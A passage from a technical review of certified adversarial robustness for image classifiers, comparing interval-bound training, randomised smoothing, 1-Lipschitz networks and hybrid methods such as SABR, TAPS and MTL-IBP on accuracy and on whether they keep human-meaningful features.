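A defender of certified training can answer that nobody should certify at 0.4. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) take roughly this position in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They defend robustness within pixel-distance balls as a minimal requirement for safe use, because people often can't see very small changes and a network should ignore them too. They write that it would be unreasonable to expect the network's output to stay the same if a change is noticeable and alters the meaning of an image.

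They prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker within the radius, under two assumptions. Images of different classes in the data must be at least 2ε apart, and the true class must stay constant throughout the ball around each image.

The CROWN-IBP network shows why the assumption about distance isn't enough. If the network certifies a 3 and an 8 at 0.4, their balls can't overlap, so the two images must differ by more than 0.8 at some pixel. The certified test images therefore satisfy the assumption about distance, but the human study shows that many violate the assumption about constancy. An image that people read differently can lie well inside a ball even if the dataset contains no image like it. Because the assumption about constancy fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and 87% is no longer a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

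Mangal and colleagues also argue that similarity of meaning can't be formally specified. Another network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues prove that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Mangal and colleagues conclude that small balls are the best available specification, while Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness within them may be a futile route to general robustness.

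The case for small radii is strong for the certified MNIST network, since its failure at 0.4 follows from the radius alone, but small radii are a weaker defence in general. Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained to be robust at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. A small radius ensures that the certificate is true in the sense people care about, but not that the network uses the features people use. Mangal and colleagues call a network that uses those features conceptually sound, and give the counterexample of a network that recognises dogs by the tennis ball next to them. They argue that robustness is necessary for conceptual soundness, and the classifier that looks only at x₂ shows that it isn't sufficient.

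A single radius may also suit some inputs and not others. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "human bound" for each text input, the largest radius within which every version keeps its meaning, where the radius is the number of replaced tokens (words or pieces of words). If only two tokens carry the harmful intent of a request, replacing both can remove it, so the human bound is at most one.

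### Colour photographs at the usual radius

A few changes within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 alter what people see in an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took an adversarially trained network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class.

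The radius of 8/255 is too large for at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, if one accepts the judgement of a few raters from the research team. For these images, a certificate would guarantee a wrong answer on the altered version. It is unknown whether certified networks have many such certificates. Only about 35% of the test images can be certified at this radius, and those may be the images whose class is hardest to change.

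Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible and say the problem arises at 16/255, where an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training would still train the network to label that image "frog". Raising the PGD training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%, which they attribute to this conflict between an image's appearance and its label. The claim that 8/255 is imperceptible is doubtful, since *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people identified over 80% of images attacked at 8/255 as altered, though noticing a change doesn't mean seeing a different class.

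Addepalli and colleagues propose a remedy for the larger radius. Their training alternates between two kinds of attacked image. When the attacked image is close to the original, as measured by a similarity score built on a robust network, the network being trained must keep its answer. For stronger attacks, its target is a mixture of its answers on the original and on an even more heavily altered version, so its answer may partly follow the change. This is adversarial training without a certificate, and Mangal and colleagues consider this kind of similarity score unsafe for certification.

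### Changes far outside the radius

Ordinary networks also ignore changes that alter what an image shows, if the changes are large enough. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from an image of a goose and move step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they remove the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then make a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like a dog, but the network still classifies it as a goose. The method worked on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

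Adversarial training may even help at these distances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that leave a network's response unchanged and asked people to classify them. People recognised the images from a robust network significantly more often than those from an ordinary one. Robust training could therefore make a network ignore too much near each image but less elsewhere. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that keep the network's answer the same.

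Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet networks with people on 1,008 generated images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They designed each image so that two robust networks would confidently choose different classes, and ten people then chose between those classes. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Exactly one of the two networks can match a person's choice on each image, so the average had to be 50%. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly better than its rivals, not that the networks were guessing.

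The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative because these networks were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not match people better. The gap can't be attributed to robust training, because the images lay outside the balls on which the networks had been trained and Reznik and colleagues had no ordinary networks for comparison. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the CROWN-IBP network on MNIST is the only certified one in these comparisons with people.

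## Whether other certified defences also lose meaningful features

The evidence that certification makes networks lose meaningful features comes from networks trained with CROWN-IBP, both in the gradient maps of Banerjee and colleagues and in the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Randomised smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks also provide certificates, but without training on interval bounds. If these networks ignored parts of the object too, certification in general would be the likely cause, and if they didn't, interval bounds would be a more likely cause.

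### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, called the base network, into a new one. To classify an image, the new classifier runs the base network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small change to the image could alter the base network's answer arbitrarily, but it barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

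Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind. If the base network gives the top class on a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the vote, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. R is an ℓ2 radius, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%. A change of size d can move 1.28 and −1.28 towards each other by at most d/0.5 each, so they can't meet until d reaches 0.64. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

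Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on the base network's internal structure, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The base network usually gets ordinary training on noisy images. Its loss contains no bound, so training doesn't push the weights to make a bound tighter. In interval bound training, that pressure can make a network ignore a bold stroke.

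Smoothing can still remove features, though partly different ones. Images of different classes must be more than 2R apart, similar to the 2ε cutoff for faint strokes, but the distance is measured in ℓ2, so small differences add up over many pixels. The table compares two features, each present in one image and absent from another.

| Feature | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | Usable at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Usable at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
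|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of brightness 0.4 covering 100 pixels | 0.4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Single dot of brightness 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | No |

A network certified by smoothing can keep a long faint stroke that no network robust at the ℓ∞ radius could use. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), too little noise gives a weak certificate, while too much destroys the information about the class.

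### Pictures drawn by following the gradient

Earlier researchers had found that changing an image step by step to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen class made the image begin to look like that class. With an ordinary network, the same procedure only makes the image look noisy. Researchers call this property of robust networks perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether smoothed networks also have it. They used a smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. Its base network had trained on noisy images but never on adversarial attacks.

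They ran PGD for 300 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, and allowed a total ℓ2 change of 40. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, that changes each value by about 26 brightness levels out of 255. The certified radius is far smaller, only about 1.5 at this noise level even if 99.9% of the noisy copies get the same class.

The altered images resembled the target class for the smoothed network and for an adversarially trained one, but not for an ordinary network. Kaur and colleagues also generated images from blurry random starting images. The results were recognisable but often incoherent, showing, for example, several overlapping solar dishes instead of one. At σ = 1, the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the class, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class over the image. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made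 little difference to the generated images.

Kaur and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, though they chose the starting images and target classes for their main examples at random. The pictures show that a smoothed network responds to some features people recognise. A gap in a picture could also reveal a part of an object that the network neglects, but Kaur and colleagues did not look for gaps. They also did not include a network trained on interval bounds, or separate the effect of training on noise from that of averaging over noise. To get better pictures, they raised the average logit for the target class, whereas the certificate is based on votes or averaged probabilities.

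Other work links these gradients to robustness in general. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust to attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) sampled images that networks assign to a given class. The samples looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed textures and recognisable parts of objects for highly robust ones. Reznik and colleagues caution that such similarities can arise from a partial overlap, so they don't prove that networks and people divide images into classes in the same way.

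### Networks whose output can only change slowly

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. If a network's list of class scores F is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance, its certificate follows from the margin M, the gap between the two highest scores:

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert_2 \le \lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

No change smaller than C(x) can alter the prediction. The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise a competing one at the same time. A change of size 1, split evenly between the two scores, moves each by 0.71 and the margin by 1.41.

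A large margin alone guarantees little robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

Designers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, because a chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Orthogonal matrices meet this condition because they only rotate or reflect vectors, which preserves all distances.

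The two-stroke network used earlier to explain interval bounds has an exact ℓ2 Lipschitz bound once all its weights are divided by √2. Each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, so this scaling makes both layers orthogonal, and the outputs become x₁ and x₂. IBP's intervals for the scaled network are still twice too wide. IBP training would push the network to drop a stroke or give each stroke its own hidden unit, but an ℓ2 Lipschitz limit gives no reason to do either.

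Many 1-Lipschitz networks replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in each small group of neurons and outputs all of them. IBP training can tighten its bounds by switching off ReLU neurons, but GroupSort has no off state.

The constraint still prevents the network from amplifying a faint difference. Two images that lie close together must get similar scores, however clearly a person can tell them apart. The network can use a faint feature, but it can certify predictions based on that feature only at a small radius. If the training loss penalises small margins, the network will rely more on features that differ a lot between classes.

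Smoothing also limits how quickly a network's output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* derives the radius that smoothing certifies from the fact that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The evidence on smoothed and 1-Lipschitz networks therefore concerns two versions of the same constraint.

### Agreement with human attention

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. With two classes, the loss pushes their average scores as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows and penalises images with small margins. They proved that, for the ideal solution, the gradient at an image points towards a matched image in the other class. If the classes are far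 enough apart, it also points to the nearest adversarial example.

An attack on such a network should therefore change what the image shows. On MNIST, following the gradient turned a 0 into a 5. On ImageNet the results were unconvincing, which Serrurier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of matching images across 1,000 classes.

They also compared gradient maps with ClickMe, a dataset of about 200,000 ImageNet images in which people marked the regions that matter for recognising the object. The score is a rank correlation between the network's map and people's marks, scaled by how well people agree with one another.

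| Network | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with human attention |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| VGG16, an older ordinary network | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human attention | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50, twice the parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

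The 1-Lipschitz networks agree with people most, even more than a network trained to agree with them. Lower accuracy can't explain this, since VGG16 is about as accurate as the larger 1-Lipschitz network and scores 0.35. The adversarially trained network is a weaker comparison because its training radius was probably small, given that it lost only about one point of clean accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from better maps instead of better features. Serrurier and colleagues replaced a fifth of each image with noise and measured how well the map predicted the drop in the network's score. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. The ordinary network's map is almost useless for showing what the network relies on, so the map's low agreement with people may understate how much the network uses the object. On a dataset of cats and dogs,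 the two correlations were much closer, at 0.091 and 0.080.

Serrurier and colleagues also used BlockMNIST, which pairs each digit with an uninformative patch. They write that their networks' maps favour the digit even more than those of adversarially trained networks, but their numbers don't support this. Among the top 20% of pixels, 16.8% lay in the patch for the 1-Lipschitz network and 16.7% for the adversarially trained one. Among the top 30%, the shares were 32.9% and 29.9%. Both networks did much better than the ordinary network, whose share was about 48%.

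Even a clear saliency map may show that a network relies on only a few features. Serrurier and colleagues observe that their cat classifier doesn't need to encode the whole concept of a cat and mainly identifies the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose. Those features are meaningful, but a person would use many others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also finds that 1-Lipschitz networks are naturally aligned with human attention. Its networks are also trained with a transport loss, so its results don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the Lipschitz limit.

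### What differs between the defences

These studies weaken the claim that certified networks in general discard meaningful features. But they don't show that interval bounds are the cause, because the comparisons differ in several other ways.

| | CROWN-IBP | Randomised smoothing | 1-Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the certificate | Bounds on each neuron | Votes on noisy copies | Margin and Lipschitz limit |
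| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Training objective | Bound on the worst-case loss | Ordinary loss on noisy images | Optimal-transport loss |
| Images in the main study | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Evidence | Gradient maps judged by eye | Generated pictures judged by eye | Correlation with people's marks |
| Reported result | Some of the object missing | Pictures resemble the class | Agreement higher than for other networks |

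The robustness requirements also differ greatly. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only a third of a brightness step. The CROWN-IBP networks had to withstand changes of eight brightness steps on CIFAR-10, and far more on MNIST. A smoothed network may keep more of the object simply because it is trained to meet a weaker requirement.

Interval bounds and smoothing are hard to compare under the same norm. Mao and colleagues explain that interval bounds suit ℓ∞ because the ball is already a box. For an ℓ2 radius of 1, a verifier would have to replace the ball with the box of all possible images, which makes the bounds meaningless. Smoothing does badly at large ℓ∞ radii. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues list a recent smoothing method with 51.98% certified accuracy at 2/255, fairly close to IBP's 55.99%. At 8/255, the method's best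 result is 14.57%, against 35.28% for IBP.

The smaller radius is therefore better for a comparison. Testing a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary margin loss would also show whether agreement with people comes from the Lipschitz limit or from optimal transport.

### Digits with corrupted pixels

CTBENCH also uses MNIST-C, a test set of corrupted digits, to test networks trained on interval bounds. Mao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on these digits by its clean accuracy, so a network with 98% clean accuracy that classifies 49% of the corrupted digits correctly scores 0.5.

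By this measure, certified training did better than ordinary training on most corruptions, which would be surprising if certified networks had discarded most of what makes a digit readable. Certified networks also beat adversarially trained ones on digits reduced to their edges, though not on striped ones, so they must still respond to outlines in some form.

Mao and colleagues also note that certified training tended either to raise the score greatly or to lower it significantly, depending on the corruption. A network that relies on few features could behave this way, doing well when a corruption spares those features and badly when it doesn't. Their own explanation is that certified training regularises a network more than these corruptions require. The test can't decide between the two explanations, because each corruption changes the whole digit instead of removing a chosen stroke.

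Robust training could contribute to the failure of both kinds of network on brightened digits. A network can satisfy the robustness requirement at radius 0.3 by treating every pixel below 0.5 as empty and every pixel above it as ink. If the background then rises to 0.6, the network treats the whole image as ink, although a person still sees the contrast between stroke and background. Since adversarially trained networks fail too, interval bounds can't be the main reason for losing this contrast.

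The training radius rarely made much difference, and the methods with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted digits. Mao and colleagues found similar patterns on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, where both kinds of robust training helped with blur, noise and pixelation but not with changes in brightness or contrast. Their measure is less suitable there because the networks' clean accuracies differ widely. At 8/255, an IBP network that kept 90% of its clean accuracy would classify about 44% of the corrupted photographs correctly, while a PGD network that kept only 70% would classify about 55% correctly.

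## Whether combining attacks and bounds gives more understandable networks

Training with loose interval bounds can make a network ignore a bold stroke that no attack could erase, while training on attacks alone produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. Researchers have therefore combined the two in several methods, hoping to make networks certifiable with less loss of accuracy. A network that loses less accuracy may also lose fewer of the features a person would use. The main evidence for this is Banerjee and colleagues' gradient maps for COLT networks, which followed the object and left out the background. However, COLT is the oldest of the combined methods discussed here, and the newer ones use attacks and bounds differently.

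### How each method mixes an attack with a bound

Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. It first trains the whole network with PGD, then freezes the first layer and uses the verifier DeepZ to enclose every output that layer could produce for images in the ball. An attack searches the enclosed region for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on that point. COLT then freezes the second layer, attacks the region enclosing its outputs, and continues in this way through the network. Each enclosed region is larger than the true set of outputs, so the attack may find points that no image in the ball could produce. Training on these points makes the later layers robust on the whole region the verifier must cover.

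SABR keeps the attack on the pixels and applies IBP to a small box around the result. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) sets the radius of this box to λε, where λ is at most 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1, λ is 0.4 (the paper's setting for MNIST at this ε), and PGD moves the pixel to 0.6. A box of radius 0.04 centred at 0.6 would extend beyond the allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6, so SABR moves the centre back to 0.56. IBP then computes the loss for the range from 0.52 to 0.60 instead of the full range. The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because an image with a higher loss may lie outside the small box.

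Certified accuracy depends heavily on where the box is placed. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and tested them on 1,000 images. Certified accuracy was 61.0% with the box around the attacked image, 27.4% with the box around the original image, and 28.3% with a randomly placed box, although the last two networks had slightly higher clean accuracy. Using a weak single-step attack to place the box still gave 58.2%.

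TAPS, one of the methods in the CTBENCH comparison by Mao and colleagues, splits the network in two. IBP computes a box that contains all the outputs of the first part, and PGD searches this box for the point where the second part has the highest loss. IBP overstates the worst case and PGD understates it, so their errors partly cancel. Suppose the second part computes the toy margin from the start of this report, 0.5 + max(0, t) − t, and IBP has confined t to the range from −1 to 1. Continuing with IBP would give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, but an attack on t finds the true minimum of 0.5. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class because a certificate has to hold against all of them. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

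MTL-IBP leaves the attack and the bound separate and averages their losses:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

On the same toy margin, an attack that stopped early had a loss of 0.40, IBP's loss was 0.97 and the true worst-case loss was 0.47. The weight τ moves the training loss between the two ends:

| τ | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial training) | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 |
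| 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 (IBP training) | 0.97 |

At τ = 0.12, the average equals the true worst-case loss. Another image or network would need a different τ, so researchers choose the value that gives the best accuracy.

### What the mixtures do to the two strokes

The two-stroke network from the section on interval bounds shows how these choices could affect features. One image contains only the first stroke, the other contains only the second, and each stroke has an adjustable strength. Attacks can't hide either stroke, but IBP training shrinks both strengths to zero. The table gives the margin each method would use in its loss when both strengths are 1. Raising the strengths together lowers the loss if the margin is positive, and shrinking them together lowers it if the margin is negative.

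| Method | Margin used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.2 | Keeps both strokes |
| COLT | 0.2 | Keeps both strokes |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.16 | Keeps both strokes |
| SABR, λ = 0.7 | −0.08 | Drops both strokes |
| TAPS, split between the two layers | −0.2 | Drops both strokes |
| IBP | −0.2 | Drops both strokes |

COLT does well here because DeepZ tracks how the two hidden units move together, so the region it encloses contains no points that no input can produce. TAPS gains nothing because all the looseness arises when IBP bounds the hidden units with a box, before the attack begins. TAPS would help if the looseness arose later in the network.

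For MTL-IBP, let both strengths equal s. The attack then finds a margin of 0.2s on each image and IBP computes −0.2s, so the loss is

$$(1-\tau)\log\big(1+e^{-0.2s}\big) + \tau\log\big(1+e^{0.2s}\big)$$

The attack term favours a large s and the IBP term a small one. They balance where e^(0.2s) = (1 − τ)/τ. The true worst-case margin settles at 4.6 with τ = 0.01 and at 2.2 with τ = 0.1. When τ is 0.5 or more, the network drops both strokes. With a small τ, the network is robust and uses both strokes. IBP can't certify it because the IBP bound remains negative, but a verifier that tracks how the hidden units move together can. This resembles the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which branch and bound can often certify although IBP almost never can.

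The thresholds of one half for λ and τ are specific to this example, and real networks can rearrange their hidden units, which the example doesn't allow. But the example gives a reason to expect that a mixture with a light bound would keep more robust features than IBP, while one with a heavy bound might not.

The settings that work best at large radii put more weight on the bound. For CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at radius 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at radius 8/255. For MNIST, they used λ = 0.4 at radius 0.1 and λ = 0.6 at radius 0.3.

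### How much accuracy the mixtures recover

Mao and colleagues tuned all the newer methods on the same seven-layer network. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
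| 8/255 | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | STAPS | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on plain IBP by about 11 points in clean accuracy, 12 in adversarial accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255 it gains almost 6 points of clean accuracy, but only 0.5 points of adversarial accuracy and 0.1 of certified accuracy, which is less than the expected variation between random seeds.

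COLT is not in the benchmark, but Müller and colleagues ran the verifier MN-BAB on its published CIFAR-10 networks. MN-BAB certified 61.02% of images at 2/255, close to SABR's 62.57%. At 8/255 it certified 27.60%, compared with 35.25% for SABR and 35.30% for a published IBP network. COLT, the method with the most praised gradient maps, therefore has much lower certified accuracy than plain IBP at the larger radius.

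Mixing attacks with bounds helps a lot at small radii but very little at large ones. When Kaulen and colleagues searched each method's settings automatically, the mixtures kept almost all of their advantage over IBP at 2/255. Their best MTL-IBP configuration reached 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy, and a SABR configuration reached 81.96% and 64.11%, while retuned IBP stayed near 70% and 56%. At 8/255, much of the gain in clean accuracy disappeared. One MTL-IBP network had 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, and an IBP network with nearly the same certified accuracy (35.09%) had 52.59% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 32.12% and 21.60% for IBP.

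The gains at 2/255 also depend on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with smaller and smaller boxes (lower λ) and certified each one with three verifiers. As the boxes shrank, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the share for MN-BAB rose at first and fell only when the boxes became very small. They suggest that the extra accuracy may rely on complex interactions between neurons that only the more precise verifier captures. If so, combined training makes networks harder to interpret, because they lack a kind of simplicity that a network needs for IBP to verify it.

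### Students of an adversarially trained teacher

The two distillation methods of 2026 train a certified student to copy a PGD-trained teacher. In De Palma's method, CC-DIST, the student copies the teacher's last hidden layer, and in AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it copies the teacher's output probabilities. AD-CERT's loss has the same form as MTL-IBP's, with the distillation loss in place of the attack loss.

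The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always rewards a larger margin. Under AD-CERT's distillation loss, the best margin between two classes is instead the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a photograph an 80% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, the target margin is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the loss smoother. The teacher's probabilities also contain information that a plain label lacks, such as that the cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

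In the main results on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 0.7 and 0.4 points higher, respectively, than that of MTL-IBP in CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy of 28.19% is below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues obtained by retuning MTL-IBP. Distillation has added much less than moving from IBP to mixtures did at 2/255.

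Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods with the same teacher, settings and verifier:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |

The comparison probably favors AD-CERT, because the shared settings were chosen for it. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-DIST at 2/255, almost five percentage points higher than in this table. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, including of the teacher, could narrow the gap.

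At 2/255, the AD-CERT student is 9 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images and 4 points less accurate under attack. At 8/255, the gaps are almost 20 points and 5 points, respectively. If the teacher relied on features that a person would recognise, the student could lack many of them.

### Using the bounds against attacks

Interval bounds can also improve resistance to attacks in networks that nobody intends to certify. Adversarial training with one large step per image can suffer catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. A toy margin shows how. Let the attacker choose t between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

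z = 1 − 4t + 8 max(0, t − 0.5).

The margin is 1 at the original image (t = 0) and falls as t rises, so a single full-size attack step goes to t = 1. The margin there is also 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The attack misses the dip at t = 0.5, where the margin is −1 and the network is wrong. IBP bounds each term separately and computes a margin of −3 and a loss of 3.05. This bound is too pessimistic, but it does penalise the steep slopes that create the dip.

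De Palma and colleagues tested three ways of adding such a penalty to single-step training. One was MTL-IBP. Another, Exp-IBP, multiplies the losses instead of adding them:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

The difference matters on deep networks, where IBP's loss can be enormous before training. With an attack loss of 0.4, an IBP loss of ten billion and a weight of 0.01, MTL-IBP's loss is about 100 million and Exp-IBP's is about 0.5. The third method, ForwAbs, penalises the width the output interval would have if every neuron were on. Computing this width takes only one extra pass through the network.

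All three prevented the collapse of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 24/255. De Palma and colleagues then tested N-FGSM, a single-step attack that starts from a noisy copy of the image and is less prone to collapse. It still collapsed at large radii. A seven-layer network trained with N-FGSM on a long schedule averaged 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255. Adding ForwAbs raised this to 14.39%, compared with 11.47% for five-step PGD. Pure IBP, which uses no attack, did better than both this combination and ten-step PGD.

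The benefits don't carry over to harder settings. On CIFAR-100, the penalties prevented the 18-layer network from collapsing at 20/255 and above. But tuning them for 24/255 greatly reduced robustness at smaller radii, and multi-step attacks remained the better choice. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255 that N-FGSM alone had avoided.

These experiments measured accuracy and training time, not features. ForwAbs improved robustness at 24/255 although IBP could certify less than 1% of the images, so a light penalty on interval bounds can make a network smoother without making it certifiable by IBP. The gains at the largest radii provide little evidence about meaningful features, because a network that is insensitive to changes of 24 brightness steps may also be insensitive to features a person can see.

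### The gradient maps for SABR

Banerjee and colleagues made maps for one newer combined method, SABR, in an appendix to the published version of their paper. For the CIFAR-10 network, they report that the map of the top neuron highlights meaningful parts of the image and removes the spurious background. They describe the MNIST network's map as "not human-aligned", "potentially because" SABR networks for MNIST are over-regularised to achieve high robust accuracy.

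If this explanation were right, the network with the poor map should be the more heavily regularised of the two. The available measurements suggest the reverse. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that SABR's propagation tightness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was almost as high as IBP's. At that radius, Müller and colleagues use a box 70% as wide as the ball, compared with 40% for MNIST at 0.1. Banerjee and colleagues give these two radii for training their robust networks. If the SABR networks were trained at the same radii, the one with the good map was trained on the relatively larger box.

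The CIFAR-10 network may instead have been trained at 2/255, where SABR's tightness is only 0.182, which would fit the explanation better. The caption to the maps doesn't include the radius or the box size.

The accuracy results don't support the explanation either. SABR lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST at either of the usual radii, and by at least 13 points on CIFAR-10. If over-regularisation means losing accuracy to satisfy the bounds, the CIFAR-10 network is more over-regularised, whichever radius it was trained for. But a small loss of accuracy on MNIST doesn't rule out a large loss of features, because a network can tell the ten digits apart from a few strokes.

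A more ordinary explanation is that the SABR maps are unreliable, since they share the weaknesses of the maps for the other networks.

Other measurements by Müller and colleagues suggest that SABR constrains a network less than IBP does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an average test image activates 35.9% of the neurons in the SABR network, 26.2% in the IBP network and 36.5% in a PGD network. They also compared the direction in which each training loss pushes the weights with the direction that would lower the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP, so SABR training conflicts less with learning to classify. But an active neuron may respond to the outline of a bird or to the sky behind it, so the features themselves still need to be examined.

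### Does better accuracy mean more understandable features?

A network that classifies more images correctly must use some information that a less accurate one doesn't, and that information might be the parts of the object that IBP training discards. But accuracy alone doesn't show which features a network uses, and this complicates the argument for combined training.

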